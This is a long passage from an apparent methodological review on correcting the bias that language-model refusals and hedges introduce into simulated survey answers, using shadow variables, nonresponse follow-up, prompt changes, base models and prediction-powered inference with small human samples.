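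Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, drop this requirement and accept a range instead of a single number. They call F a weak shadow variable and propose using language models to produce it. Their main case is a company whose customers often don't rate its service. The company still has the chat transcripts, so a language model can read each one and judge, for example, whether the problem was solved. The judgement can be inaccurate or biased, as long as it is unrelated to whether the customer left a rating among customers with the same true rating and recorded characteristics.

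To calculate the range, let w(y) be the number of missing answers for each recorded answer y. For every value f of the measurement, the numbers must satisfy

Σ α(f, y) × w(y) = β(f),

where the sum runs over the possible answers. Here α(f, y) is the share of all cases with measurement f and recorded answer y, and β(f) is the share with measurement f and no answer. A computer then finds the lowest and highest averages that fit these equations with no w(y) below zero. In the invented survey, there are two equations and two unknowns, so the range shrinks to one number. With a five-point scale and a yes-or-no F, there are two equations and five unknowns, and a range remains. It is never wider than the worst-case bounds. If F is pure noise, it is no narrower either.

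Chen and colleagues tested this on 3,300 customer-service dialogues from the Chinese retailer JD.com, all with satisfaction ratings from 1 to 5. They used language models playing customers to decide which ratings to hide. On average, the range was 0.23 points wide with a weak shadow variable and 2.05 without one. The middle of the range was 0.06 points from the true average, closer than the estimate from any of the single-estimate methods, including Heckman's. However, they used the language model's judgement as an ordinary predictor in Heckman's model and describe no separate instrument, so this was a weak test of that method.

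The best measurements came from prompts that asked a neutral auditor a narrow factual question, such as whether the issue was resolved. Prompts that included a customer's persona tended to predict ratings better, but they were more likely to pick up traits that affected whether the customer responded.

The 89% figure may not carry over to refusals. No model refused anything in this test, and the researchers paired each dialogue with a persona at random. The persona traits that made a customer reluctant to respond were therefore unrelated to the dialogue, which helped most of the measurements meet the assumption. When a model does refuse, the cause may be related to the dialogue.

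### A second model as the shadow variable

For a simulated survey, the obvious way to get F is to send every prompt to a second model. The second model's answers can be systematically too mild and still work as F, which would not be true if they were used to fill the blanks. Suppose the second model gives a hostile answer for 40% of the personas that are hostile in the first model and for 5% of the others. The calculation still gives 30%, as long as these rates are the same for refused and recorded personas.

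The method underestimates hostility when the second model is milder for exactly those personas that the first one refuses. Suppose the rates among the recorded answers are again 80% and 20%, but something in the refused prompts also makes the second model cautious, so that only half of the refused hostile personas get a hostile answer from it. Of the 185 refused personas, 82 (44.3%) now have a hostile F. The same equation gives p = 41% and a total of 22.5%, so the method recovers only about a third of the missing 11.6 points.

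Two models trained to avoid the same content could easily behave like this. In Ricciuti's study, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o refused most often on the same four elections. Adding a third or fourth model would narrow the range further, but it would be just as wrong if all the models avoided the same content. The method also needs a value of F for every persona, and the second model may itself refuse.

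Researchers can reduce the problem by including known triggers, such as the persona's religion, in X and doing the calculation within each group. But X can't include the whole prompt. The second model receives only the prompt, not the answer the first model would have given, so within groups that share the same prompt, F and Y would be related only by chance and F would be useless. If X contains less, the details left out of X that make F informative may also trigger refusals.

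A base model is a better candidate than another aligned model because it has not learned to avoid hostile content. But it could still err in the other direction. If the phrase "very religious" makes the aligned model refuse and the base model more hostile, p will be too high unless X includes religiosity.

No test can confirm that F is valid, although an impossible result, such as a p above 100%, would show that it isn't. Chen and colleagues therefore add a sensitivity analysis that lets the odds of a missing answer vary with F by a chosen factor. In the example with two cautious models, the researcher would have to allow a factor of 2.5 to be sure the range included the correct 30%, but could not learn that number from the file.

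An answer the first model gave earlier in the same conversation, like the one about neighbours, is probably the most promising shadow variable for refusals. Unlike a second model's output, it can reflect the position the first model has taken in that run. But it can also influence later answers, since a persona that has just objected to an immigrant neighbour may then sound more hostile than it otherwise would.

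## Does asking again recover the missing answers?

Bounds, selection models and shadow variables deal with missing answers without collecting them. Survey researchers can also go back to some of the people who did not answer and try harder to get a response. Hansen and Hurwitz, in *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (1946, reprinted in 2004), designed a method for this when mail questionnaires were cheap but often ignored, while interviewers were expensive but got an answer from nearly everyone. They proposed mailing the questionnaire to the whole sample, then sending interviewers only to a random subsample of the people who did not reply.

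Of n people in the sample, let n₁ reply by mail and n₂ not reply. Let ȳ₁ be the average of the mail replies and ȳ₂ the average of the interviews. The estimate is

ȳ = (n₁ȳ₁ + n₂ȳ₂) / n.

In the invented survey of 1,000 personas, 815 answered, 18.4% of them with hostility, and 185 refused. Suppose the researcher picks 37 of the 185 at random and somehow obtains the missing answer from each. About 30 of those answers, or 81.1%, will be hostile, and the estimate is

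(815 × 0.184 + 185 × 0.811) / 1,000 = 30%,

which is correct. The bias disappears even though 148 personas still have no answer, and the researcher did not have to assume anything about why the model refused. The cost is some precision, since following up only 37 personas adds a standard error of about 1.1 points.

Asking a language model again costs almost nothing, so the researcher can follow up all 185 and avoid that extra error. Following up every nonrespondent in a human survey costs much more. *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* (Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel, 2018) describes the US Census Bureau's research on subsampling for its 2017 Economic Census, where a letter with a web address is cheap and a phone call or certified letter is expensive. The Canadian Social Survey limited its telephone follow-up to a random subsample in two rounds (Mather, Boulet and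 Brennan, 2024, *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys*).

The method works as designed only if nearly everyone in the subsample answers the second time. When some don't, statisticians have to weight the ones who do, and Thompson and colleagues do this by assuming that the remaining gaps are missing at random. That brings back the assumption the follow-up was meant to avoid. If the model again refused half of the 30 hostile personas and 5% of the other seven, the estimate would be 27.8%. This is still much better than 18.4%, but no longer unbiased.

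Late replies can also introduce bias. In *Extending Hansen and Hurwitz's Approach for Nonresponse in Sample Survey*, Demnati quotes the 1946 paper's rule that questionnaires arriving after the deadline "must be excluded from the sample" unless they come from someone in the follow-up subsample. People who reply late without an interviewer's visit are not a random selection of those who had not replied by the deadline. Thompson and colleagues say many survey managers find it "extremely distasteful" to discard such replies and include them despite some bias. A researcher makes a similar mistake by resending every refused prompt and treating the answers that come back as representative of those still missing.

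### Whose answer is the second one?

Follow-up also assumes that people give an interviewer the same answer they would have written on the form. Demnati points out that this may be false, because a person's answer can differ with each method of asking, and the survey records only one of those answers.

This matters more for a language model, whose model quantity is defined only for a stated procedure. Let Y₁ be the answer under the original procedure and Y₂ the answer under the follow-up procedure. Complete follow-up recovers the original model quantity if

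E[Y₂ | R = 0] = E[Y₁ | R = 0],

where R is 0 for the personas that the model refused the first time. The individual answers may differ as long as the averages agree. No one can check this equation directly, because Y₁ is missing for all of these personas. The same problem made randomised wording a doubtful instrument.

The researcher can partly check the new procedure by also using it on a random sample of the personas that did answer, and comparing their old and new answers. Suppose that with a new prompt, 81% of the refused personas are hostile, but the hostile share among the other 815 also rises from 18% to 30%. The prompt has changed some answers, and the researcher can't tell how much of the 81% comes from that change. If the 815 had kept their answers, the 81% would be more believable, though the prompt might still affect the refused personas differently.

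### Sending the same prompt again

Repeating the prompt unchanged keeps the procedure the same, but whether it recovers missing answers depends on what varies between attempts. The table shows three ways the invented survey could have produced its 185 refusals. In each, the researcher allows up to five attempts per persona and keeps the first answer.

| How the model behaves | Still blank | Estimate |
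|---|---|---|
| Each persona has a fixed answer, and on every attempt the model has a 50% chance of refusing a hostile one and a 5% chance of refusing any other | 0.9% | 29.3% |
| Each persona has a fixed answer, and the model refuses the same 185 personas every time | 18.5% | 18.4% |
| Every persona would give a hostile answer in 30% of runs, and the model refuses half of those runs and 5% of the others | 0.02% | 18.4% |

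In the first case, repetition removes nearly all of the bias. In the second, it does not help, but the blanks remain visible. The third case is the most misleading because the file becomes almost complete while the estimate stays 11.6 points too low. When the model refuses a hostile run, the researcher draws again and usually gets a mild one. A provider's filter that screens finished answers could produce this pattern.

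Researchers can look for the third case by repeating the prompts that the model answered. If a persona's answer never changes, a refused run would probably have produced the same answer. If the answer varies, the refused runs may be the ones that would have produced hostile answers.

Models often give the same answer in repeated runs, as in Didenko and colleagues' cultural-values test, but a refusal does not always recur. In the abortion-stigma survey, Llama refused at least once for 107 personas but answered for 90 of them in another run. GPT-4.1, however, refused the Wikipedia page on the history of abortion every time.

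### Asking for shares instead of an answer

A researcher can ask the model what percentage of a group would choose each option instead of asking it to play a person. This may lead to fewer refusals, since the model only has to report that some people hold a view. The model may still refuse, as Claude 3 Haiku did when asked to estimate Kamala Harris's popularity. This approach also replaces a persona's answer with a forecast about a group.

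Models are often more accurate when they forecast a group's distribution of answers than when they answer repeatedly as a member of the group. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared the two approaches in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 84 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a US survey of about 60,000 people. They divided Americans into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology, which gave 1,680 combinations of question and group. For each combination, the model answered 20 times as a member of the group and separately predicted the group's whole distribution of answers.

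The predicted distribution was closer than the role-played one to the real distribution in 77.3% of the combinations, and its average was closer in 72.7%. The largest difference was in spread. On average, the standard deviation of the role-played answers was 0.42 below that of real people, while that of the predictions was 0.04 above it. In many combinations, the model gave the same answer all 20 times it role-played. Role-play sometimes did better where real people nearly all agreed, because the predictions gave too much weight to minority views.

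The predictions were less accurate for conservatives. The mean error in the average was 0.147. In a regression, this error was 0.065 higher for very conservative groups than for moderates, but only 0.013 higher for very liberal ones. If a model refuses more often for conservative personas, many of the gaps that forecasts fill would be in the groups where forecasts are least accurate. The study covers one small, older model, and the real survey results were published before its training data ended, so the model may have seen some of them.

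If a researcher keeps the 815 recorded role-played answers and fills the 185 blanks with forecasts, the refused personas may also look different from the others only because they were measured differently. Using forecasts for everyone avoids this problem, but the result then describes what the model predicts about people rather than what its personas would say.

*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) shows that the options simulated respondents tick can differ widely from the probabilities they give. Several models played up to 500 personas each and answered questions that allow more than one choice, such as which events a person had experienced in the past year. In one format the personas ticked the options that applied, and in the other they gave a probability for each option. Across three surveys, personas never ticked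 66 of the 128 options (counting each option once per model), but every option got a probability above zero. In two of five models, no simulated American had visited an emergency room, compared with 22.1% of real respondents.

The model had answered, so such a gap is not a viewpoint lost to refusals, although it looks like one. Giving probabilities reduced the average error by 4.5 to 7.3 percentage points in all eight comparisons without a limit on the number of choices. But a persona that gives an option a 20% chance might still never tick it. On a German question with a limit of two choices, the probabilities from two models added up to 620% and 760%, while real people's choices added up to 192%. For those models, giving probabilities increased the error by 10.5 and 20.5 percentage points until Doudkin scaled the totals down.

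### Changing the format or the wording

Smaller format changes matter too. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, generated 32 million simulated answers to compare eight ways of getting a multiple-choice answer from a model. They used ten open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families and four sets of real answers: votes in the 2016 US election, the 2017 German election and the 2025 German election, and American views on social change. The prompt described a real respondent and told the model to act as a political scientist predicting that person's answer, so the model was forecasting rather than playing the respondent.

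Three of the methods read the answer from the probabilities the model assigned to its next word. Three others each required a fixed format: one option, reasoning followed by one option, or a probability for every option. In the last two, the model first wrote freely and then classified its own text.

Asking the models for a probability for every option matched the answers of population groups best overall. Compared with reading the probabilities of the first word, it reduced the total variation distance by 0.22 for the 2017 German election and 0.30 for the 2025 one. The reduction for the US election was 0.03, which was not statistically significant. The format that required the models to choose one of the listed options predicted individual votes best in all three elections. Letting the models reason first did not consistently help.

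In this comparison, Ahnert and colleagues counted invalid answers as wrong when they scored individual predictions, but for groups they excluded every run with more than 10% invalid answers. The group results therefore provide little evidence of how well a method works on models where it often produces invalid answers. A format that accepts only the listed options has the opposite weakness, because it turns every refusal or hedge into an answer.

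The study also tested whether a model gives the same answer when the options appear in reverse order or are labeled with letters. With the single-option format, chance-corrected agreement was 0.74 for the largest models, 0.49 for those with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 0.18 for the smallest. When answers were read from first-word probabilities, agreement was only 0.27 even for the largest models. A second answer in a new format is therefore a poor substitute for the first, especially for small models.

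Researchers also reword prompts to get franker answers, which can change the answers a model was already willing to give. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, tested four rewordings on ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that others will approve of. The researchers measured it by how much further the simulated answers leaned towards the approved option than real people's did, on a scale from −1 to 1. With the original wording, the average bias was 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.12 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini.

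The next table shows how each change affected the average absolute gap between simulated and real answers. A negative number means the simulated answers moved closer to people's.

| Change | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording in the third person | −0.065 | +0.043 | −0.050 |
| Reversed question | +0.012 | +0.157 | +0.114 |
| Instruction to value logic and evidence | −0.051 | −0.018 | +0.042 |
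| Request for sincerity, with a promise not to judge | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065 |

Only three of the 12 changes were clear enough that they would probably hold for other questions: the improvement from neutral wording in Llama 8B, and the two increases from added instructions in GPT-4.1-mini. In a further test, third-person wording alone reliably narrowed the gap for both models. But asking how "this respondent" would answer moves the task from role-play towards forecasting, so the gap may have narrowed because the question measures something different.

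Reversing a question can change its subject. One original item asked about couples in which the man works and the woman looks after the home. The reversed version asked about couples who share paid work and care of the home, and all three models did much worse on it. A person can approve of both arrangements, so an answer to one question can't replace an answer to the other.

Even when rewording a prompt produces less socially approved answers, those answers may be further from what real people say. Llama 70B already supported same-sex marriage less often than real respondents did, with a gap of −0.17, and the neutral wording widened the gap to about −0.36. A researcher who judged the new prompt by how many unpopular opinions it produced would have thought it a success. Rewording also does not reliably reduce refusals. Lyman and colleagues saw more refusals when they added instructions.

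### Would a less aligned model do better?

If the refused prompts are sent to another model, the new answers all come from a different source, and even two sizes of the same model can disagree. In Chapala and colleagues' test, Llama 8B leaned too far towards the approved answer on same-sex marriage, while Llama 70B leaned too far the other way. A base model rarely refuses, but its answers are useful for estimating the population quantity only if they resemble those of real people.

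The largest test of this is *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), which uses 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of behavioural experiments. The researchers turned each session into a text transcript and measured how much probability a model gave to each response the person made. In one experiment, people judged whether strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" were English words. The researchers compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families with versions trained further to follow instructions, reason or process images.

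The base model predicted people better in almost every comparison, but not by much. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for vision models. The further-trained models' most likely answers also matched people's less often, so the difference isn't only due to further training making models too consistent. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the newer base models were better than the older ones.

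This is strong evidence about behaviour in experiments but weaker evidence about opinions. The gap was largest in language and reasoning tasks, where people make mistakes that developers train models to avoid. The study did not examine refusals, so it can't show whether base models give the hostile answers that people would give. The evidence from opinion surveys is mixed. Base models were closer to Americans' economic views in Grief-Albert and colleagues' study, but in the *SimBench* study alignment helped on questions where people mostly agree. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of safety training varied widely between model families in a Taiwanese survey.

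Further training can also make a model more like people when that is the aim. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model trained on human responses from some of the same experiments. On new tasks, it predicted people's responses better by 0.28 standard deviations. For estimating the population quantity, training on human data may therefore matter more than avoiding alignment.

### Complete data about the wrong public

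For the model quantity, asking again can fill gaps left by server outages and unreadable outputs. It can also fill gaps left by chance refusals if the persona's answer doesn't change between runs. A clearer prompt can fix misunderstandings, provided it doesn't change the other answers. When a model always refuses a persona, only a new procedure can produce an answer, and that answer can't be treated as a result of the original procedure. Researchers will also miss hedges that were recorded as neutral answers, because they don't know which ones to ask about again.

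Recovering every missing answer would not remove the difference between the model quantity and the population quantity. The personas in Doudkin's study that never went to an emergency room had answered the question, and asking them again would mostly have repeated the error. Adding personas would not have helped much either, because each consisted of four characteristics and a panel of 500 contained only 57 to 120 distinct prompts.

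Binz and colleagues found that a natural remedy, giving the model a more detailed persona, did little to improve its predictions of individuals. Telling it a participant's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire answers changed its accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations.

A close match with published survey totals would not prove that the simulation works. Doudkin asked the same models directly, without personas, what share of the population would choose each option. The average error was 6.3 percentage points, compared with 12.4 for the personas' choices, and the direct question was more accurate in all nine comparisons. For three narrower groups with no published figures, neither method was more accurate than repeating the national figures. A model can therefore get the national totals roughly right without simulating anyone,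 and still be wrong about the groups for which researchers most need simulated answers.

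## What can answers from real people correct?

Weighting, bounds and repeated questioning can at best recover the model quantity. To estimate the population quantity, a researcher needs answers from some of the people being simulated. A fairly small random sample of them is enough to remove the bias, including the bias from refusals, but the simulated answers then add much less information than the same number of real answers would.

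### Adding the average gap

The general method comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Suppose a researcher has the demographic details of N people, and a model simulates an answer for each. The researcher also interviews a separate random sample of n people from the same population and has the model simulate them too. Let M be the value recorded for a simulation and H the person's own answer. The estimate is

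(average of M over the N people) + (average of H − M over the n people).

The corrected estimate is the ordinary silicon estimate plus the average gap between people and their simulations. Over repeated samples, the silicon estimate averages E[M] and the gap averages E[H] − E[M]. The E[M] terms cancel, leaving E[H], the population quantity. This holds even if the simulations are inaccurate. If a model would call 40% of personas hostile but only 30% of people are hostile, the corrected estimate will centre on 30%.

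Survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name "difference estimator", with older kinds of prediction in place of a language model. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a close relative for coding texts, called design-based supervised learning. A language model labels every document and experts label a few. A statistical model then predicts the expert label from the language model's label and anything else known about the document. Each document gets the corrected value

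g + (A / π) × (H − g),

where g is the prediction, H the expert's label, A is 1 if an expert labelled the document and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the researcher would choose it for labelling. The researcher must know π, and it must be above zero for every document. If g is simply the language model's label and the experts label a simple random sample, averaging these values gives essentially the same estimate as the formula above.

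In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) apply prediction-powered inference to studies that combine human and simulated participants. They treat people as the gold standard and the model's predictions as "potentially informative observations". Their framework also helps a researcher with a fixed budget decide how many human and simulated participants to use.

All three methods replace a missing-data problem the researcher doesn't understand with one the researcher controls. The missing values are now the answers of the people who weren't interviewed, and they are missing completely at random because the researcher chose at random whom to interview.

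### What to do with the refusals

A refusal leaves M blank. The researcher can choose a value in advance, such as 0, and record it for every refusal in both samples. M no longer represents an opinion in those rows, but the method doesn't require it to.

The invented survey of 1,000 personas has 150 hostile answers and 185 refusals, so the simulated average with refusals coded 0 is 0.15. Suppose that 30% of an independent random sample of 200 people are hostile, and that the simulated average for the same 200, coded the same way, is also 0.15. The corrected estimate is

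0.15 + (0.30 − 0.15) = 0.30.

The simulations don't change the estimate here, which equals the human average. They help when the 200 people are unrepresentative by chance. If the human average had been 0.32 and the simulated average for them 0.17, this would suggest that the sample contained slightly too many hostile people. The estimate would still be 0.15 + (0.32 − 0.17) = 0.30.

Dropping the refusals from both samples changes what the researcher is estimating. The simulated averages still cancel, leaving E[H | R = 1], the average real answer among people whose simulation did not refuse. If the model's recorded answers match those people's own, the correction is zero and the estimate is 18.4%, the same biased figure as before. This method discards the interviews with people whose simulation refused, even though those interviews already contain their real answers.

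Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, list three assumptions behind the basic method, which we can check against refusals:

- The people interviewed come from the same population as everyone else. A model's refusals don't affect this, provided the researcher keeps everyone in.
- The rule that produces the predictions doesn't depend on the data in the study. A code chosen in advance satisfies this, but one chosen after looking at the 200 people's answers does not.
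- Everyone has the information needed to make a prediction, so that a prediction exists for each person. Refusals leave some people without one, and coding them as a value fills the gap.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version of the method in which the prediction can use any information that is easy to observe. That can include whether the model refused.

The method works even for a persona that the model always refuses, which weighting can't correct for. The simulations of such people all have the same value, so they don't show how those people differ, but the interviews still cover them. If the model refuses everyone, M is constant and the corrected estimate is the human average.

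The researcher needs to use the same model version, prompt, number of retries and coding rule for both samples. Suppose the researcher simulates the 1,000 people in September and the 200 in November, after an update that makes the model refuse fewer hostile answers. If the simulated average is 0.15 in September and 0.27 in November, and the 200 people's real answers average 0.30, the corrected estimate is 0.15 + (0.30 − 0.27) = 0.18. Simulating everyone in one shuffled batch avoids this mismatch.

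In an experiment, refusals may be more common in one condition than in another, as they were in Bose's minimal-group study. The researcher should then calculate the gap separately for each condition, using people randomly assigned to it. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026), a guide to an R software package, describes combining human participants with a model's predictions in randomised experiments.

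Real answers can correct the error from hedges recorded as neutral answers, because these hedges can be treated like any other wrong prediction. Every method that starts from the response indicator fails on them. In Kotte's test, hand-labelling a random sample of the abortion tweets would show that the share Zephyr labelled as against abortion was about 40 points too low. Adding that gap to Zephyr's share would correct it, without the need to identify which labels were hedges.

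### How much precision the simulations add

With independent samples, the standard error of the corrected estimate is

√(Var(H − M) / n + Var(M) / N).

Interviewing 200 people and ignoring the simulations gives a standard error of 3.2 points. The next table shows what the simulations add in the best case, where every recorded answer matches the person's own.

| Data used | Estimate | Standard error |
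|---|---|---|
| The 200 people alone | 30% | 3.2 points |
| Corrected, refusals coded 0 | 30% | 2.8 points |
| Corrected, refusals coded 1 | 30% | 2.0 points |
| Corrected, refusals dropped from both samples | 18.4% | 1.4 points |
| Corrected, a model that never refuses | 30% | 1.4 points |

The simulations are worth about 75 extra interviews when refusals are coded 0, compared with 800 if there were no refusals. Coding refusals as 1 works better than coding them as 0 because most of them replace hostile answers. The researcher can't be sure of this beforehand, but design-based supervised learning can treat "refused" as its own category, so that the statistical model learns what people typically say when their simulation refuses. It predicts each person's answer from other people's interviews, so that nobody's own answer influences their prediction. One of the smallest standard errors in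 the table is for an estimate that is 11.6 points too low, so a small standard error doesn't show that the researcher has handled refusals correctly.

The figure of 2.8 points is very optimistic because it assumes that a persona built from a few characteristics reproduces one particular person's opinion whenever the model answers. If only half of the people with a hostile simulation are hostile themselves, compared with 30% of people overall, the standard error rises to 3.9 points, which is worse than ignoring the simulations. In this example, the correction improves on using the 200 interviews alone only if at least 81% of the hostile simulations belong to hostile people.

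*PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the simulations a weight, λ:

(average of H over the n people) + λ × (average of M over the N people − average of M over the n people).

Setting λ to 0 uses only the interviews, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, so the researcher can choose the value that minimises the standard error. When half of the hostile simulations are right, the best λ is about 0.2. The standard error is then just under 3.2 points, and the 1,000 simulations improve precision about as much as six extra interviews would.

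In large samples, the tuned estimate is never less precise than the interviews alone. In small samples it can be less precise, because the researcher has to estimate λ from the same few interviews. Song and colleagues cite a result for normally distributed data in which, with 100 interviews, tuning helps only if the correlation between predictions and answers is above about 0.10. That is a weak correlation, but a model that refuses many of the informative cases might not reach it.

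A researcher can also use the refusals to decide whom to interview. Design-based supervised learning allows unequal chances of selection as long as they are known. Suppose the researcher interviews 100 of the 185 people whose simulation refused and 100 of the other 815, and weights the answers accordingly. In the best case, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points, because the interviews concentrate on people whose simulation gave no answer. This resembles Hansen and Hurwitz's follow-up of people who didn't return a questionnaire, except that the researcher interviews the person instead of asking the model again. If the recorded answers are often wrong, the gain shrinks or disappears, because each of the 815 has too small a chance of being interviewed.

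### Tests on surveys

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test. The researchers used three questions from US surveys, about what people had eaten in the past day, whether their standard of living was better than their parents' had been, and how well Supreme Court justices keep their politics out of their decisions. Four models (GPT-4o mini and three small open ones) simulated the respondents in four ways. Two used prompts, with or without a description based on the person's earlier answers, and two used fine-tuning on survey data. The researchers then corrected each estimate with 100 real answers.

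Without correction, the estimates were off by 35% to 86% of the true value, averaged over the three questions. A baseline with no language model, which reused earlier answers about food and picked random answers to the opinion questions, was off by 24%. With the tuned correction, the average error was between 2.8% and 5.4%.

The gain in precision was much smaller. Krsteski and colleagues measured it by effective sample size, the number of people whose answers alone would give an equally precise estimate. The largest gain was 14%, on the food question, which made 100 people equivalent to 114. On the two opinion questions, the gains were between 1% and 6%. The average λ was 0.15 for food, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so most of the improvement in accuracy must have come from the 100 people's own answers.

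Without tuning, the formula gave worse estimates than leaving out the simulations. With λ fixed at 1, the average errors were 7% to 19%, and the estimates were only as precise as those from 57 to 68 people.

More human data doesn't make the simulations much more valuable. *This human study did not involve human subjects* reports that when Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, the effective sample size rose to at most 11,275.

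*Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a much smaller human sample. In a South Korean survey from May 2020, 1,466 people had rated the accuracy of true and false claims about COVID-19 on a four-point scale. The researchers used the answers of 74 of them to correct simulations of the rest. The next table shows the average ratings for three of the simulators.

| Simulator | False claims, before and after | True claims, before and after |
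|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples, all claims at once | 1.77 → 2.12 | 3.45 → 3.08 |
| Prompt with five people's answers as examples, one claim at a time | 2.02 → 2.11 | 3.13 → 3.07 |
| Model fine-tuned on the 74 people | 1.57 → 1.58 | 3.21 → 3.19 |
| Real people | 2.04 | 3.13 |

Of the two simulators that used only prompts, the correction moved the less accurate one closer to the truth and the other further away. After correction, the two gave nearly the same figures, which suggests that both had picked up a chance error from the same 74 people. An unbiased method can still be less accurate than a biased one in a particular sample, especially a small one. But a researcher without the full survey could not have known which simulator to leave uncorrected.

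The correction barely changed the fine-tuned model's rating of false claims, even though that rating was far too low. The model had already been trained on the answers of the 74 people used for the correction, so its predictions were more accurate for them than for everyone else, and the correction missed most of the error. Researchers therefore have to divide their human data between training and correction. When Krsteski and colleagues tried different splits of 1,000 answers about food, using 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction gave the smallest error.

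### Tests on coded texts

Corrections can help more when a model codes texts, because the model has the text and not just a description of its author. Egami and colleagues used labels from the open model Flan-UL2 and 100 hand labels to estimate how common various categories were in 17 sets of texts. For misinformation, the model's labels were 78% accurate, but the share estimated from them was off by 9 points. The corrected estimate had almost no bias and a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the hand labels alone. Getting the same improvement by hand would take about 35 more labels. For toxicity, the model was only 57% accurate and its estimated share was off by 35 points. The correction again removed the bias, but the typical error was 4.9 points, hardly better than the 5.0 for hand labels alone.

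In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models repeat 37 coding tasks from published social science and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos were more right-wing than another's. Design-based supervised learning and a related method reduced false positives to the intended rate, but raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. This is probably because the corrected estimates have wide margins of error that reflect the actual uncertainty, while uncorrected estimates have narrow margins around values that may be wrong.

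Using 100 human labels and no model labels gave a false-positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correcting them. A small human sample may be the better choice for researchers who mainly want to avoid reporting an effect that doesn't exist.

### Correcting the estimate or improving the simulation

*This human study did not involve human subjects* argues that researchers who want to draw firm conclusions about people should correct their estimates statistically rather than rely on making simulations look human. Simulated answers that closely match human answers on some questions may not match them on the next. To substitute a model for people safely, a researcher would have to show that its training data didn't contain the study's materials and that its errors were unrelated to anything the analysis compares. The paper points out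 that a researcher who could show the second would have little need for the simulation.

The second condition is particularly doubtful when models refuse or soften hostile answers, because those errors are concentrated in certain opinions and groups. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, even when labels were 90% accurate, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

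The paper also cites a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments. Models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. On sensitive subjects such as race and gender, the share of main effects that a model reproduced fell from 77% to 42%.

A good objection to correction, which the paper raises, is that by the time a researcher has interviewed enough people to estimate the gap reliably, the interviews alone may answer the question. With gains of 1% to 14%, this will often be true. Better models could increase the gains, but only up to a point, because people are hard to predict. They often give different answers when asked the same question twice, and their view on one issue may be a poor guide to their view on another.

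There is still a strong case for correcting simulated answers with real ones, because the size of the error is otherwise unknown. Simulations that look more human make the correction more precise, but they can't replace it.

### Small groups

A correction that is right for the whole population can be wrong for every group in it. In the weighting example, the invented survey has two groups of 500, one 50% hostile and the other 10%. With refusals coded 0, the simulated shares are 25% and 5%, which makes the overall share 15 points too low. Adding 15 points to each group gives 40% and 20%. The overall share is then correct, but the difference between the groups is 20 points instead of 40.

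Krsteski and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they applied one overall correction to seven groups in the food survey. The error fell in six of them, but for women it rose from 4.6% to 7.3%.

Correcting each group separately solves the problem only if each group has enough interviews. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a random sample of 200 people will contain about ten of its members. An estimate of a 30% share based on their answers alone would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points, and simulations that add a few per cent to the effective sample size would barely reduce that error. The groups that models refuse to play most frequently are often small, so researchers may have to recruit extra people from them.

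### Questions nobody has been asked

Researchers can't calculate the gap between simulated and human answers to a question without the human answers. Some researchers have proposed simulating people who can't be interviewed, such as past populations, but this kind of correction is impossible for those simulations.

Using the gap between the model's and people's answers on one question to correct another assumes that the model errs by the same amount on both. In Krsteski and colleagues' study, prompts based on people's earlier answers gave an error of 20% on the Supreme Court question, 50% on living standards and 82% on food. Refusals also vary between questions, so the gap on a question the model answers freely would be a poor estimate of the gap on one it often refuses.

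### People who also decline

The correction relies on interviewing a random sample, but some of the people chosen will refuse to answer. Song and colleagues tested several versions of the method on housing data in which the gaps in the real answers depended on the answers themselves. Every version gave biased estimates, as did using only the recorded answers.

When some people also decline to answer, simulations can reduce the resulting error or increase it. Suppose 60 of the 200 people in the invented example are hostile, or 30%, and 20 of those 60 decline to answer. Of the 180 people who remain, 22.2% are hostile. If the people who decline are as likely as other hostile people to have a simulation that refused, the simulated average among the 180 is 11.1%. The original formula then gives 15% + (22.2% − 11.1%) = 26.1%, which closes about half of the gap between 22.2% and 30%. But if all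 20 are people whose simulations also refused, the simulated average is 16.7% and the estimate is 20.6%, which is less accurate than the human answers alone.

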